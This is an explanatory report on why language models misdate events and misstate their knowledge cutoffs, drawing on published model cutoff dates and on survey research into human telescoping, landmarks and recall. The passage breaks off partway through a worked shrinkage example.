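# Why language models misdate events and misjudge their own knowledge cutoff

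## Knowledge cutoffs and the ways a date can be wrong

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that produces text by predicting, from the words so far, what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on text collected up to some date, called its knowledge cutoff, and people use it for months or years afterwards. These models put events in the wrong year, give exact dates for events they have little information about, misstate their own cutoff and base calculations on the wrong current year. People also misdate events they remember, an error that survey researchers call telescoping and have studied since the 1960s.

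The term "knowledge cutoff" is part of the problem because it refers to several dates, which can be more than a year apart. There are several because of how a model acquires its knowledge.

### How a model comes by its knowledge

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In pre-training, the developer runs collected text through it. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these steps, the weights hold much of the text's information about the world. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for its model Claude Opus 5. The sources include web crawls, public and licensed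 datasets, physical texts and material generated by other models. Developers also clean the text they collect. Anthropic mentions filtering and removing duplicates for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Training processes dates as ordinary text and does not index facts by when they happened. From an article reporting that a minister resigned "on Tuesday", a model can learn about the resignation but not the year, unless the article's dateline has stayed attached. Recent events are at a further disadvantage because less has been written about them. An event from 2015 has a decade of anniversaries, retrospectives and encyclopedia edits behind it, while one from the week before the developer stopped collecting text has only the first reports.

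Pre-training alone produces a program that continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, the developer gives it further training, called post-training, on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Anthropic (2026) describes the aim of this stage as an effective assistant whose behavior fits the company's written values. For dates, post-training mostly affects whether the model admits that it does not know, hedges, or names a cutoff when asked for one. Nearly all the pre-training text is older than the model, so it is unlikely to contain that model's cutoff. A model that names one has therefore learned the answer in post-training, read it in its instructions, taken it from text about earlier models, or guessed.

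After that the weights stop changing. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, every Claude model name refers to a fixed snapshot, so a model in its tenth month of service has the same weights as on its first day. Models can stay in service long after their knowledge ends. The comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that Claude Haiku 4.5, which has solid knowledge only to February 2025, was still in the line-up in September 2026. Fable 5.1 has data to June 2026 and will not retire before September 2027. A developer can give a model fresh text to draw on while answering, such as a search result or a line with today's date, but this doesn't change the weights.

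### Five dates on one timeline

Take an invented model called Larch.

| Month | What happens | Name of the date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Larch names this month when a user asks where its knowledge ends | Self-reported cutoff |
| November 2024 | Larch's knowledge of chess tournaments runs out here | Effective cutoff, for chess |
| March 2025 | The developer's website gives this month as Larch's cutoff | Stated cutoff |
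| June 2025 | The latest text in the training data dates from this month | Training data cutoff |
| December 2026 | A user types a question | Today's date |

The training data cutoff depends on the files in the developer's training set, and the stated cutoff is the date the developer chooses to publish. The effective cutoff is the date to which a model's knowledge of a given source or subject extends, and researchers have to estimate it by testing. One model has many effective cutoffs. Larch, for example, might know about film releases up to spring 2025 but tax law only up to summer 2024. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked, and it can be wrong like any other answer. The model's weights do not contain today's date.

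The first four dates can fall in any order. A model could also name a month later than anything in its data. Larch's self-reported date is the earliest, so Larch may tell a user who asks about the autumn of 2024 that this period is beyond its knowledge when it is not.

### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes two cutoffs for most of its models. The training data cutoff is when the data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff and January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff. The model's full name includes the date 29 September 2025. On that date, its newest training data was about two months old, but its reliable knowledge ended about eight months earlier. An event from April 2025 falls between the two cutoffs, so the model may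 have detailed, partial or no knowledge of it.

Both dates are stated cutoffs in this report's terms, because the developer publishes them. The reliable cutoff amounts to the developer's estimate of a single effective cutoff for all subjects, and its definition sets no threshold for "extensive". The table adds later models, with dates from the pages already named and, for Opus 5, from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*.

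| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

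In the upper rows the two dates are three to six months apart, and from Opus 4.7 down they are the same. The newer models may be about as reliable on their last months of data as on the months before, or Anthropic may now choose the dates differently. We can't tell which from the published dates. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed the single month June 2026 for the whole main line-up (Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5).

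Even when two cutoff dates match, a third date can differ. According to the training summary for Opus 5, some data was collected up to July 2026, two months after the published training data cutoff. The documents probably do not contradict each other, because a page crawled in July 2026 may contain text from 2009, and the training corpus also includes prompts and preference ratings, which need not contain any news. Still, "the latest text used in training" is less precise than it sounds.

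Sources disagree on Sonnet 4.6's training data cutoff. The table above gives January 2026, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model was trained on data up to August 2025. The help page gives the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, but for Sonnet 4.6 it appears to give the reliable cutoff, labeled as the training data cutoff. If Sonnet 4.6 reports its cutoff as August 2025, the answer will therefore be either exactly right or five months off, depending on which page is used to check it.

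Other developers tend to give one date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026, which is precise to the day but doesn't show how much the model's knowledge thins out before then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. By the developer's own account, then, effective cutoffs within a single model may differ by fourteen months. The earlier date was already well in the past when the family appeared. Google's *Gemini models* lists January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was last updated in November 2025. Newer models have since been released, including Gemini 4 Argon, which has an October 2026 entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, and the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

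### Four errors

A wrong date in a model's answer can come from four faults. Two of them concern what the model "believes" about itself or the present, where "believes" refers only to the date its answers imply.

A model can describe an event accurately but put it in the wrong year. Larch correctly explains how a container ship struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and brought it down, but dates the collapse to 2023 instead of March 2024.

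A model can also give an exact date without any information about the event. A user asks when a village library in Wales opened, and Larch answers "14 May 1987", although its training text contained nothing about the library.

A model can also misjudge its own knowledge cutoff. Larch gives a user April 2024 as its cutoff, but two questions later it names the winner of the November 2024 American presidential election.

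The last kind of error is getting the current date wrong. In December 2026, a user asks Larch for the age of a woman born in March 1990. Larch calculates from 2025 and answers 35, but the woman is 36.

These faults are easy to confuse because it is rarely clear from a single answer which one caused it. A model that answers "2023" for the bridge might be misremembering the date or guessing. Follow-up questions help, because a model that can name the ship and the river knows the event and is wrong only about the year. But a model may know enough about an event to get the decade right but not the year, so in practice there is no sharp line between a misdated event and an invented date.

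Answers given as intervals are worse because two errors can cancel out. Suppose a user asks Larch in December 2026 how many calendar years have passed since the bridge fell. Larch puts the collapse in 2023 and the present in 2025, so it answers two. The bridge actually fell in 2024, so the correct answer is also two, and a test that checks only the interval would mark Larch correct even though it had both years wrong. The two errors also need different remedies. Including today's date in the instructions could correct the woman's age, but it wouldn't help Larch correct the year of the collapse.

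### The direction of an error, and the confidence behind it

For a misdated event the basic measure is the signed dating error:

signed dating error = date given − true date
for the bridge: 2023 − 2024 = −1 year

A positive result means the model dated the event too recently, which survey researchers call forward telescoping, and a negative result means it dated the event too long ago. Months are a better unit than whole years when the answers are precise enough, because a model that dates a December 2024 event to January 2025 scores +1 year for an error of one month.

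The mean signed error shows whether a model tends to date events too early or too late, and the mean absolute error shows how far off its dates usually are. Both are needed because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed mean. If Larch dates five events two years too late and five others two years too early, its mean signed error is zero, but its mean absolute error is two years.

The same subtraction works on the other dates. Larch's assumed year of 2025 is one year behind the real one. Its self-reported cutoff of April 2024 is 7 months too early compared with its effective cutoff for chess, 11 months too early compared with its stated cutoff, and 14 months too early compared with its training data cutoff. Because the error depends on which cutoff is used for comparison, a figure for how badly a model misjudges its own cutoff means little unless that cutoff is specified.

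Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 in every 100 dates it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. If only 55 are, it is overconfident. Ranges can be checked the same way. About nine in ten of the ranges given with 90 percent confidence should contain the true date, and the share that do is called the coverage. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. One that knows nothing about Welsh libraries can be perfectly calibrated if it answers "some time between 1850 and 2010, probably", but it has no justification for stating "14 May 1987" as fact, even if that happens to be close. Greater knowledge does not always improve calibration. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false claims, and Anthropic found a surprising number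 of cases in which it answered confidently while unsure. In a test on 41 subjects that let models decline to answer, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often. These tests covered facts in general, and the results may not hold for dates.

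## Survey experiments on how people misdate events

Surveys often ask people to list every event of some kind from a recent period, such as crimes against them in the past six months or house repairs in the past month. To answer, people have to remember each event and decide whether it happened within that period. Suppose thieves broke into a man's garage eight months ago and he reports it as a crime from the past six months. He has telescoped the burglary forward by at least two months. If the burglary happened five months ago and he leaves it out because he thinks more than six months have passed, he has telescoped it backward.

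He might also have forgotten it. In *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974), a review of research on survey error, Sudman and Bradburn call this "omission" and treat it separately from telescoping. Forward telescoping adds events to a survey's total and forgetting removes them, so the total can be about right even when many individual answers are wrong. Most experiments on telescoping vary how the question defines the start of the period and then compare totals. A few compare individual answers with records.

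### House repairs in the United States

Neter and Waksberg (1964), in *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews*, tested a way to keep older events out of the total. They worked for the US Census Bureau, whose interviewers visited the same households several times and asked about spending on alterations and repairs. In a bounded interview, which had to be the second or later, the interviewer first told the household which jobs it had reported last time, then asked what else it had paid for since and checked the new answers against the old list. If a household now described a December paint job as a January one, the interviewer could find it on the list and strike it out. In an unbounded interview, the household reported on the period with no earlier list to check against.

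Sudman and Bradburn reprint the results, which run from February 1960 to March 1961. When the question covered one month, households in unbounded interviews reported 40 percent more jobs and 55 percent more spending than those in bounded interviews. Some of that gap may come from conditioning rather than telescoping. People who have sat through several interviews may report less because they are tired of the questions, and only the bounded group had been interviewed before. Neter and Waksberg therefore calculated the excess twice, with and without an allowance for conditioning.

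| Size of job | Excess spending, no conditioning | Excess spending, allowing for conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 34% | 4% |
| $20 to $99 | 71% | 33% |
| $100 and over | 54% | 54% |
| All jobs | 55% | 39% |

The allowance removes nearly the whole effect for the smallest jobs and makes no difference for the largest. The overall figures are rough, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, but even the lower one is more than twice that.

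The excess also depends on how long a period the question covers. For jobs of $100 or more, it fell from 54 percent of spending over one month to about 20 percent over six months. The percentage can fall even if people date events no better, because misdated events enter mostly across the start of the period and make up a smaller part of the total when the period is longer. Sudman and Bradburn illustrate this with an invented household that dates most of its milk purchases a few days too recently. Over the latest week, it reports seven purchases instead of five, an excess of 40 percent. Over four weeks, it reports 20 instead of 16, which is twice as many extra purchases but an excess of only 25 percent.

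Forgetting, by contrast, makes people report fewer events. Neter and Waksberg found that households asked about three months instead of one reported substantially fewer small jobs but almost as many large ones. They also found that asking about six months instead of one reduced the number of jobs reported for the most recent month. Those jobs were no older than before, so memory decay cannot explain the loss. Bounding corrects neither kind of loss, and Sudman and Bradburn think a diary is a better method for small repairs.

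The 55 percent reflects a net effect on total spending, from the jobs that households moved into the month minus any that they moved out of it. A household that dated its new roof to the 20th of the right month instead of the 5th would not affect the result. Neter and Waksberg could conclude that households had moved more spending toward the present than away from it, but their totals don't show the size of a typical dating error in days or weeks.

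### Bounding in the crime survey

The best-known use of bounding since then is in the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which began in 1972 as the National Crime Survey. Interviewers return to each household every six months. The *NCVS OMB Supporting Statement Part B*, an official description of the survey from 2021, gives the usual number of interviews as seven and lists bounding as a main benefit of the design because it helps prevent interviewers from counting the same crime twice.

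Moore (2014) estimated that about 15 to 20 percent of interviews after the first are unbounded. People move, and new tenants at a sampled address have no earlier interview to refer back to. *Since the eruption of Mt. St. Helens, has anyone beaten you up?* (Loftus and Marburger, 1983) quotes an estimate from the late 1970s that 82 percent of interviews were bounded but supplied only two-thirds of the reported crimes. These figures imply that an unbounded interview produced, on average, more than twice as many reported crimes as a bounded one.

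That difference can't all be attributed to telescoping. The survey did not randomly assign households to bounded or unbounded interviews, and people who have just moved may suffer more crime than those who have stayed put. *Disentangling the Effects of Bounding and Mobility on Reports of Criminal Victimization* separated the effects of bounding and moving, using data from the survey's supplement on crime at school. It found that unbounded interviews significantly affected only reports of property crime, while moving significantly affected only reports of violent crime. Moore adds that the mode of the interview, such as in person or by telephone, usually changes after the first one, and that people tire over the series. So the gap between first and later interviews in the crime survey is weaker evidence about how people date events than the repair experiment, although the survey is far larger.

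### A volcano in place of a date

Bounding is also expensive because it takes two interviews to get one usable answer. The estimates that Loftus and Marburger describe could not include crimes from the first interview. They looked for a way to get the same benefit from a single interview and settled on landmark events, which are memorable events with a known date. They thought people might find it easier to say whether a theft happened before or after such an event than whether it happened more than six months ago.

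Mount St. Helens, a volcano in Washington State, had its first major eruption on 18 May 1980. Exactly six months later, Loftus and Marburger began asking people in Seattle and on flights to and from the Pacific Northwest whether anyone had stolen from them, robbed them or attacked them. Some heard the question with the phrase "during the last 6 months" and others with "since the first major eruption of Mt. St. Helens", which covered the same period. Three later experiments also compared separate groups but used other landmark events.

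| Respondents | Way of marking the start | Reported being a victim |
|---|---|---|
| 144 people in Seattle and air travelers | "Last 6 months" | 7 of 76 |
| | Since the eruption | 1 of 68 |
| 200 students | "Last 6 months" | 11% |
| | The same, after thinking of a personal event from about then | 2% |
| 498 people at shopping centers | "Last 6 months" | 16 reports |
| | Since New Year's Day | 8 reports |
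| 720 people by telephone | "Last 6 months" | 20 (8.3%) |
| | The same, with the exact starting date | 15 (6.3%) |
| | Since New Year's Day | 8 (3.3%) |

The telephone experiment tested whether a landmark helps only because it has a definite date. If so, "since last December 16" should have worked as well as "since New Year's Day". The exact date reduced the number of reports somewhat, but the landmark reduced it significantly more. Something else about New Year's Day must help, but Loftus and Marburger leave open what.

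The counts are small, and a lower count is not necessarily more accurate. If the entire drop in reports in the telephone experiment came from removing telescoped crimes, then 12 of the 20 crimes reported by the "last 6 months" group, or 60 percent, had happened before the period began. This is possible. When the researchers questioned the seven victims in the first experiment further, two said the crime had happened before the period began, two were sure it had happened in the summer, and three no longer knew. But a landmark might also lead people to leave out crimes they should have reported, which would lower the totals in the same way.

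In their remaining experiment, Loftus and Marburger could check the answers to two questions. They asked 132 people a set of questions about a period described as a number of months, then the same questions with the period described as the time since the eruption. One question was whether the person had had a birthday in the period. Of the 31 people who produced a valid driver's license, two answered wrongly when given the number of months, and none did when given the eruption. The other question concerned the failed American attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, which took place a few weeks before the eruption. When the question gave a number of months, 64 percent wrongly placed the attempt within the period, and 46 percent still did when it named the eruption. Because the eruption version always came second, some people may have changed their answers only because they had reconsidered.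 In a trial of the reverse order, people almost always gave the same answer twice, perhaps because they still had the eruption in mind.

### When the landmark is itself misdated

The hostage question also shows a weakness of the method. The rescue attempt was among the biggest news stories of that spring, the kind of event a survey might choose as a landmark. Yet nearly half of the respondents placed it after the eruption, when it had actually happened only weeks before. Some of them may have thought the question was about the captivity, which was still going on, but probably not all of them did.

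Loftus and Marburger acknowledge that people may telescope landmarks forward as well. If someone remembers the eruption as a June event, "since the eruption" covers too short a period, and if they have also moved a May theft to June, the landmark may not improve their answer. *Telescoping of Landmark Events* (2000), by Gaskell, Wright and O'Muircheartaigh, later found that people do misdate events prominent enough to serve as landmarks. A survey therefore has to test whether its own respondents can date a landmark, however famous it is. Around Seattle, all but one of the people whose questions mentioned the eruption correctly placed it in May. New Year's Day needs no such test, but it marks the start of a six-month period only for interviews around the beginning of July. With a personal landmark, researchers depend on the date the respondent gives, and Loftus and Marburger report no check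 of the dates given by the 200 students.

### A visit as the landmark: food in Addis Ababa

A survey team can also create its own landmark. Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2020) did this in *Telescoping Causes Overstatement in Recalled Food Consumption*, a study in Addis Ababa in January and February 2020. They randomly assigned households to two groups and got usable answers from 890 households. One group had a single visit, at which an interviewer asked whether the household had eaten each of 128 foods in the last seven days, and how much. The other group had an extra visit exactly seven days before the interview from a survey supervisor, who usually stayed less than five minutes and wore a uniform so that people would remember them. At the interview, these households reported what they had eaten since the supervisor's visit.

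The extra visit in Addis Ababa was a form of bounded recall without a list of earlier reports. Neter and Waksberg's interviewers could strike out a repair that was already on record, but the supervisors in Addis Ababa recorded no meals, so their visit could only help people remember when the week had begun. Households without the extra visit reported food worth 16 percent more per person, as if they had included an eighth day in the week. The published version, *Telescoping Error in Recalled Food Consumption* (2022), gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.4 to 25.9 percent.

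The excess was 40 percent of the value for meat and eggs, 10 percent for staple crops, and close to zero for foods that people ate nearly every day. This makes sense if people calculate how much they ate of everyday foods but try to recall each time they ate the others. Someone who eats bread daily can multiply a daily amount by seven, but someone who eats chicken occasionally has to remember whether the last time was six days ago or nine. The excess raised measured protein by 16 percent and calories by only about 9 percent, so a government that relied on the single visit would think that its people ate better than they did.

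As in the repair study, the households with two visits might have become less cooperative. People who want to finish a list of 128 foods quickly soon learn that "no" is the fastest answer. Abate and colleagues think this unlikely. Impatient people would probably say "no" more often toward the end of the list, but the gap between the groups did not grow there, and impatience would not obviously affect chicken more than bread. These are good arguments, but nobody weighed the food. The experiment therefore shows that the two forms of the question give different totals, but leaves some doubt about which is closer to the truth.

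According to Abate and colleagues, an Indonesian experiment found food consumption 24 percent higher with unbounded recall, while a similar experiment in the Marshall Islands found no difference. But the Marshall Islands experiment hardly tested bounding, because the first visit did not mark the start of the period in the question. Interviewers still asked about "the last 7 days" after that visit, and visits were often eight or more days apart.

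Researchers knew of the problem before any of these experiments. In 1953, Mahalanobis and Sen noticed that Indian households recalled eating much more in a week than researchers found by weighing the food of other households. Some early World Bank living-standards surveys used two visits for this reason. By 2000 two-visit surveys were becoming rare, which Abate and colleagues attribute to cost and inconvenience, not to any evidence that bounding had failed.

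### Checking dates against police records

To measure the dating error for a single event, researchers need a record of the date that doesn't depend on the respondent's memory, such as a police file for a crime. Loftus and Marburger cite a check of the national crime survey against police files in which victims moved about 20 percent of the crimes from before the reference period into it. This gives a rate per event, which a comparison of totals cannot provide, but it doesn't show how many days or months each crime was moved.

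Czaja, Blair and colleagues (1994), in *Respondent Strategies for Recall of Crime Victimization Incidents*, measured that distance. They selected burglaries, robberies and assaults from police files in a small metropolitan area in Illinois and interviewed 374 of the victims. The interviewers did not know which households had a crime on file. Victims were randomly assigned a question covering either six or nine months. Half were also asked to recall a personal event from around the start of that period, such as a birthday or a new job. Those who could not think of one were given a news event instead, either the Challenger space shuttle explosion or the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

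Victims who reported the crime dated it about six days too recently on average. Early and late errors partly cancelled out in that average, and individual answers ranged from 114 days too early to 219 days too late. Burglary victims were the most accurate. Czaja and colleagues suggest that some of them had filled in insurance forms and so had given the date more than once.

The average also hid a difference between the two periods. People asked about nine months tended to date the crime too recently, as earlier research on telescoping would suggest, while people asked about six months more often dated it too early. Backward telescoping is therefore not always rare, and its frequency can change with the length of the period. It is also hard to detect in a total, because a crime that someone wrongly places before the period is left out, just like one they have forgotten. Sudman and Bradburn's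 review covered many studies that counted events, which may partly explain why backward telescoping came to seem uncommon. Earlier research on medical events, summarized by Czaja and colleagues, found forward telescoping more often for serious events and backward telescoping more often for minor ones, but these effects were small and not robust.

Landmarks had little effect in Illinois. People who named a personal event as a landmark made somewhat smaller dating errors than people with no landmark, but the difference was only marginally significant, and landmarks did not significantly affect whether victims reported the crime. This need not contradict Loftus and Marburger, whose landmarks cut the number of reports by half or more, because police files placed every Illinois crime inside the period, which left no older crimes for a landmark to exclude. The result even gives their experiments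 some support. If landmarks made people omit crimes they should report, fewer of the Illinois victims with a landmark should have reported theirs, and Czaja and colleagues found no clear sign of that. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest loss, particularly for robbery, which was reported by 78 percent of the victims without a landmark but only 60 percent of the ten who had named a personal one.

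Checking answers against police records also leaves gaps, because the records contain only reported crimes. Only about a third of the assault victims mentioned the assault to the interviewer, and most victims had known the attacker, so many may not have thought of it as a crime. The study's findings about dates come only from people who remembered the event and were willing to talk about it.

### Timelines, and errors of exactly a year

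A timeline shows the respondent several landmarks at once. It is a sheet of paper divided into months or years, on which people mark the events they can date and then fit the others in between. An event history calendar is a larger grid with rows for subjects such as work, housing and family, and the interviewer usually fills it in. Researchers hope that one entry will bring others to mind and that contradictions will become visible. Catching contradictions matters because dating errors tend to spread. In a Belgian study of people's life histories, misdating one event made people more likely to misdate the next.

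In one early study, people who had already listed their medical visits from memory added 18 percent more when given a timeline, and a check against their medical records found no rise in false reports. But this was their second attempt, which might itself have helped. Van der Vaart (2004), in *The Time-line as a Device to Enhance Recall in Standardized Research Interviews*, made a proper comparison with a split-ballot test, in which a random half of the respondents filled in a timeline and the other half did not.

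The analysis covered 1,083 Dutch adults aged 22 to 30, who answered questions in 1991 about the courses they had taken since 1983. They had answered the same questions in 1987, and van der Vaart checked their recall of the first four years against those earlier answers. People in the timeline group wrote their age at the top of each year, marked events such as a wedding or a stay in hospital, and then drew in their courses, jobs and periods of unemployment.

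The timeline helped people remember how many courses they had taken. In the timeline group, 80 percent gave the same number as in 1987, compared with 76 percent of those without it. The timeline group was less likely to report fewer courses than in 1987 (7 percent against 16) but more likely to report more (13 percent against 8). Some of the extra courses may be real ones that people forgot to mention in 1987, but others are probably earlier or later courses that people misdated to the period. Because the 1987 answers also relied on memory, we can't tell from the comparison which courses were forgotten and which were misdated.

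The timeline made almost no difference to the accuracy of dates overall. The average error in the year when the first course began was 0.34 years with it and 0.36 without. People had little room to improve, since 71 percent of those without a timeline gave the right year and 95 percent were within a year of it. The timeline clearly helped only with part-time evening courses, which van der Vaart considered the least memorable kind. It cut the average error for those from 0.80 to 0.44 years. That comparison included only 94 people, but the pattern resembles the one in Addis Ababa, where the extra visit made the most difference for food that people ate only now and then. Aids for dating events seem to help most when people have neither a routine nor a vivid memory to rely on.

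Van der Vaart also found that most errors were close to 12 months or a multiple of 12. Survey researchers call this clustering heaping. It usually comes from rounding, as when people say "a month ago" for anything between three and six weeks, and it can move an event into or out of a reference period. Rounding is probably not the main cause in the Dutch data. In the study, 92 percent of the courses began in August or September, so anyone who had been to school could get the month right without remembering anything about the particular course. People got the year wrong instead. Marking weddings and jobs on a timeline did not reduce the heaping.

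## Explanations of human dating error and what they predict for models

Households in unbounded interviews reported too many recent repairs, while the crime victims in Illinois misdated events in both directions. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for such errors, some based on flaws in memory itself and others on how people turn a vague memory into a definite answer. The difference matters for language models because they also give definite answers but never lived through the events.

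### Time compression

According to the time compression account, people judge old events to be more recent than they are because distant stretches of time seem shorter, just as distant fence posts seem closer together than near ones. The account draws on the Weber–Fechner law, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of its stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. If the law applies to the past, the step from one month ago to two feels as large as the step from one year ago to two. *Formal Models of Memory Based on Temporally-Varying Representations* (2022) describes mathematical models in which memory samples the past on this kind of scale.

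A logarithmic scale does not have to make dates too recent, however. Suppose a man's sense of how long ago something happened can be off by a factor of 1.2 either way. He will place a 10-month-old event between about 8 and 12 months ago, and a 50-month-old event between about 42 and 60 months ago. His error is larger for the older event, but he is as likely to overestimate its age as to underestimate it. His dates would be biased only if he also treated the distance he feels as proportional to real time. In the simplest version, he would then date everything too recently, and the oldest events by the most.

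In *Memory for Time*, Janssen, Chessa and Murre (2006) found that people judged remote news events to be much too recent (forward telescoping) and recent ones to be slightly too old (backward telescoping). Compression can still fit this result if people judge the age of moderately old events correctly, since recent events would then seem too old and remote ones too recent. But other accounts predict the same pattern without compression.

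### Detail as a sign of recency

Memories fade, so people could use how much they remember about an event to judge how recent it is. Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982), in *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, called this the accessibility principle. They tested it with 19 pairs of similar events from 1973 to 1980, one more memorable than the other. Fifteen student-age people rated how recent each event was on a scale from 0 to 9. The more memorable events had happened slightly earlier on average, but people rated them as more recent, at 5.7 against 5.1. The crash of a DC-10 airliner in Chicago in May 1979 scored 7.1, while a DC-10 crash in Antarctica that November scored 5.5.

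In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues took 40 events from newspaper front pages of early January 1982. One group wrote down everything they could remember about each event, and another group rated how recent it was. New groups did the same about two weeks and two months later. The recency ratings correlated with the number of facts recalled at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, but with the true dates at only 0.18, 0.41 and 0.34. This difference is less striking than it looks because all the front pages came from a span of eight days, so the true dates could hardly vary, while the number of facts could vary a great deal.

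The principle also fails in some settings. When eleven diarists dated events from their own diaries, how well they remembered an event had almost no correlation with whether they dated it too early or too late.

Repetition can instead make events seem older. Sherman and Yousif (2025), in *An Illusion of Time Caused by Repeated Experience*, showed people a long series of pictures, some of them several times, and then asked when each picture had first appeared. People recognized the repeated pictures more often, but placed their first appearance as much as 25 percent further back than that of pictures they had seen once at about the same time. When asked in one experiment which of two pictures had come first, they chose the repeated one 78 percent of the time, although it had always come second. The effect persisted when the researchers spread the pictures over five days. Similarly, Zauberman,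 Levav and colleagues (2010), in *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far*, found that an event felt more distant when people could think of more later developments connected with it, while unrelated later events had no such effect.

These findings are compatible with the accessibility principle if detail and repetition are different cues. Knowing a lot about a single plane crash may make it feel recent, while remembering five separate appearances of a picture may suggest that the first was long ago. Sherman and Yousif doubt that people deliberately use repetition this way, because those who reported using the strategy more did not show a larger effect. But the effect did depend on remembering that the picture had come up before. When people know a famous event in detail and have heard about it many times, the detail may make it seem more recent and the repetition may make it seem older.

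### Unbiased errors and a limit at the present

A survey can collect too many recent events even if people's dates are right on average. Rubin and Baddeley (1989), in *Telescoping Is Not Time Compression*, derived this from three assumptions. People remember recent events better than old ones. Their dates are as likely to be too early as too late, but the errors grow in proportion to the time since the event. People can mistakenly include events from before the survey period, but not events from the future.

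Suppose a question covers the last 12 months, and dating errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the event's age.

event 14 months old: standard deviation = 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 months
probability of dating it less than 12 months ago = P(z < −2 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.24

event 10 months old: standard deviation = 0.20 × 10 = 2 months
probability of dating it more than 12 months ago = P(z > 2 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.16

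Here z is the error measured in standard deviations. Both events are two months from the boundary, but people remember the older one's date less precisely, so the date they report crosses the boundary more often. If one event happens every month and people forget none, the same calculation for events of all ages shows that dating errors move about 1.3 events into the period and about 0.8 out. People then report about 12.5 events instead of 12, even though they don't tend to date any single event too recently.

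That is a surplus of about 5 percent, and because the errors are proportional to age, it would be the same for a period of any length. In the house repair study, the excess was 39 to 55 percent of spending for a one-month period, so errors of this size are too small to explain it. Forgetting reduces the surplus. If people remember 80 percent of events from 10 months ago but only 60 percent of those from 14 months ago, the probabilities become 0.13 and 0.14, which are nearly equal. Larger errors, like those Rubin and Baddeley measured, increase the surplus.

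Rubin and Baddeley asked psychologists to date invited talks from a two-year period. The errors grew by 0.4 days for every day that had passed since the talk. Rubin and Baddeley used these errors and the rate of forgetting to predict the true dates of the talks that people would place within a 5-month period. They later replicated the findings with talks that the psychologists themselves had given.

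They also found that the psychologists' dates tended to err toward the middle of the two-year interval, with old talks dated too recently and recent talks dated too early. This directional error could arise even if the underlying memories were unbiased, because near either limit of the interval there is more room for error toward the middle than toward the limit.

### Boundaries and round numbers

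Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn (1990), in *Reports of Elapsed Time*, also concluded that memory itself was unbiased. Participants underestimated how much time had passed since an event, and the researchers attributed this to two steps in forming an answer.

In one of these steps, people set an upper boundary on reasonable answers. Suppose someone's memory of a 50-day-old event is off by about 10 days either way, and they rule out any answer over 60 days. Their average answer will be about 47 days, because the boundary cuts off the largest overestimates but none of the underestimates.

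The other step is rounding. People tend to answer with values such as 14, 21, 30 and 60 days, which get further apart as they increase. If people choose the nearest value, they will answer "30 days ago" for events between 25½ and 45 days old. Events spread evenly over that range would be about 35 days old on average, so rounding would make them seem about 5 days too recent. Events between 45 and 60 days old round up to 60 instead, so the net bias depends partly on how old the events are.

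The evidence on boundaries is mixed. When 200 people dated 64 news events under different boundaries, forward telescoping seemed to depend on the boundary, as this account predicts, but this effect disappeared after the researchers removed guesses. Removing guesses also made backward telescoping much rarer. The experiment suggests that guesses cause much of the backward telescoping, and that boundaries are not the main cause of forward telescoping.

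A boundary at the recent end should shift date estimates earlier. That may have happened to the eleven diarists, who dated the same events again about ten years after the first test. Their average error changed from 24 days too recent to 72 days too early. They could be sure that every event was older than the first test, which probably gave them a memorable latest possible date. This explains the change only partly, because a latest possible date prevents some estimates from being too recent but does not by itself make others too early.

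The form of the question also affects people's answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir, in *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, found that people gave shorter estimates when asked how many days remained until an event than when asked for its date. They suggest that people start from the present and count outward, but stop too soon. Janssen and colleagues found that people dated events more accurately with calendar dates, such as "July 2004", than with answers such as "3 weeks ago".

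### Pull toward a typical date

People could also produce errors toward the middle by combining a vague memory with a general idea of when such events tend to happen. Statisticians call the general idea a prior, and its pull on the estimate shrinkage:

estimate = w × memory + (1 − w) × prior mean
w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + memory variance)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, or typical error, so a vaguer memory has a larger variance and counts for less. Suppose a woman thinks of news events as dating from around 2015, give or take 6 years, and can remember the year of any one event to within about 4 years.

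w = 6² ÷ (6² + 4²) = 36 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.69
event of 1998: 0.69 × 1998 + 0.31 × 2015 ≈ 2003
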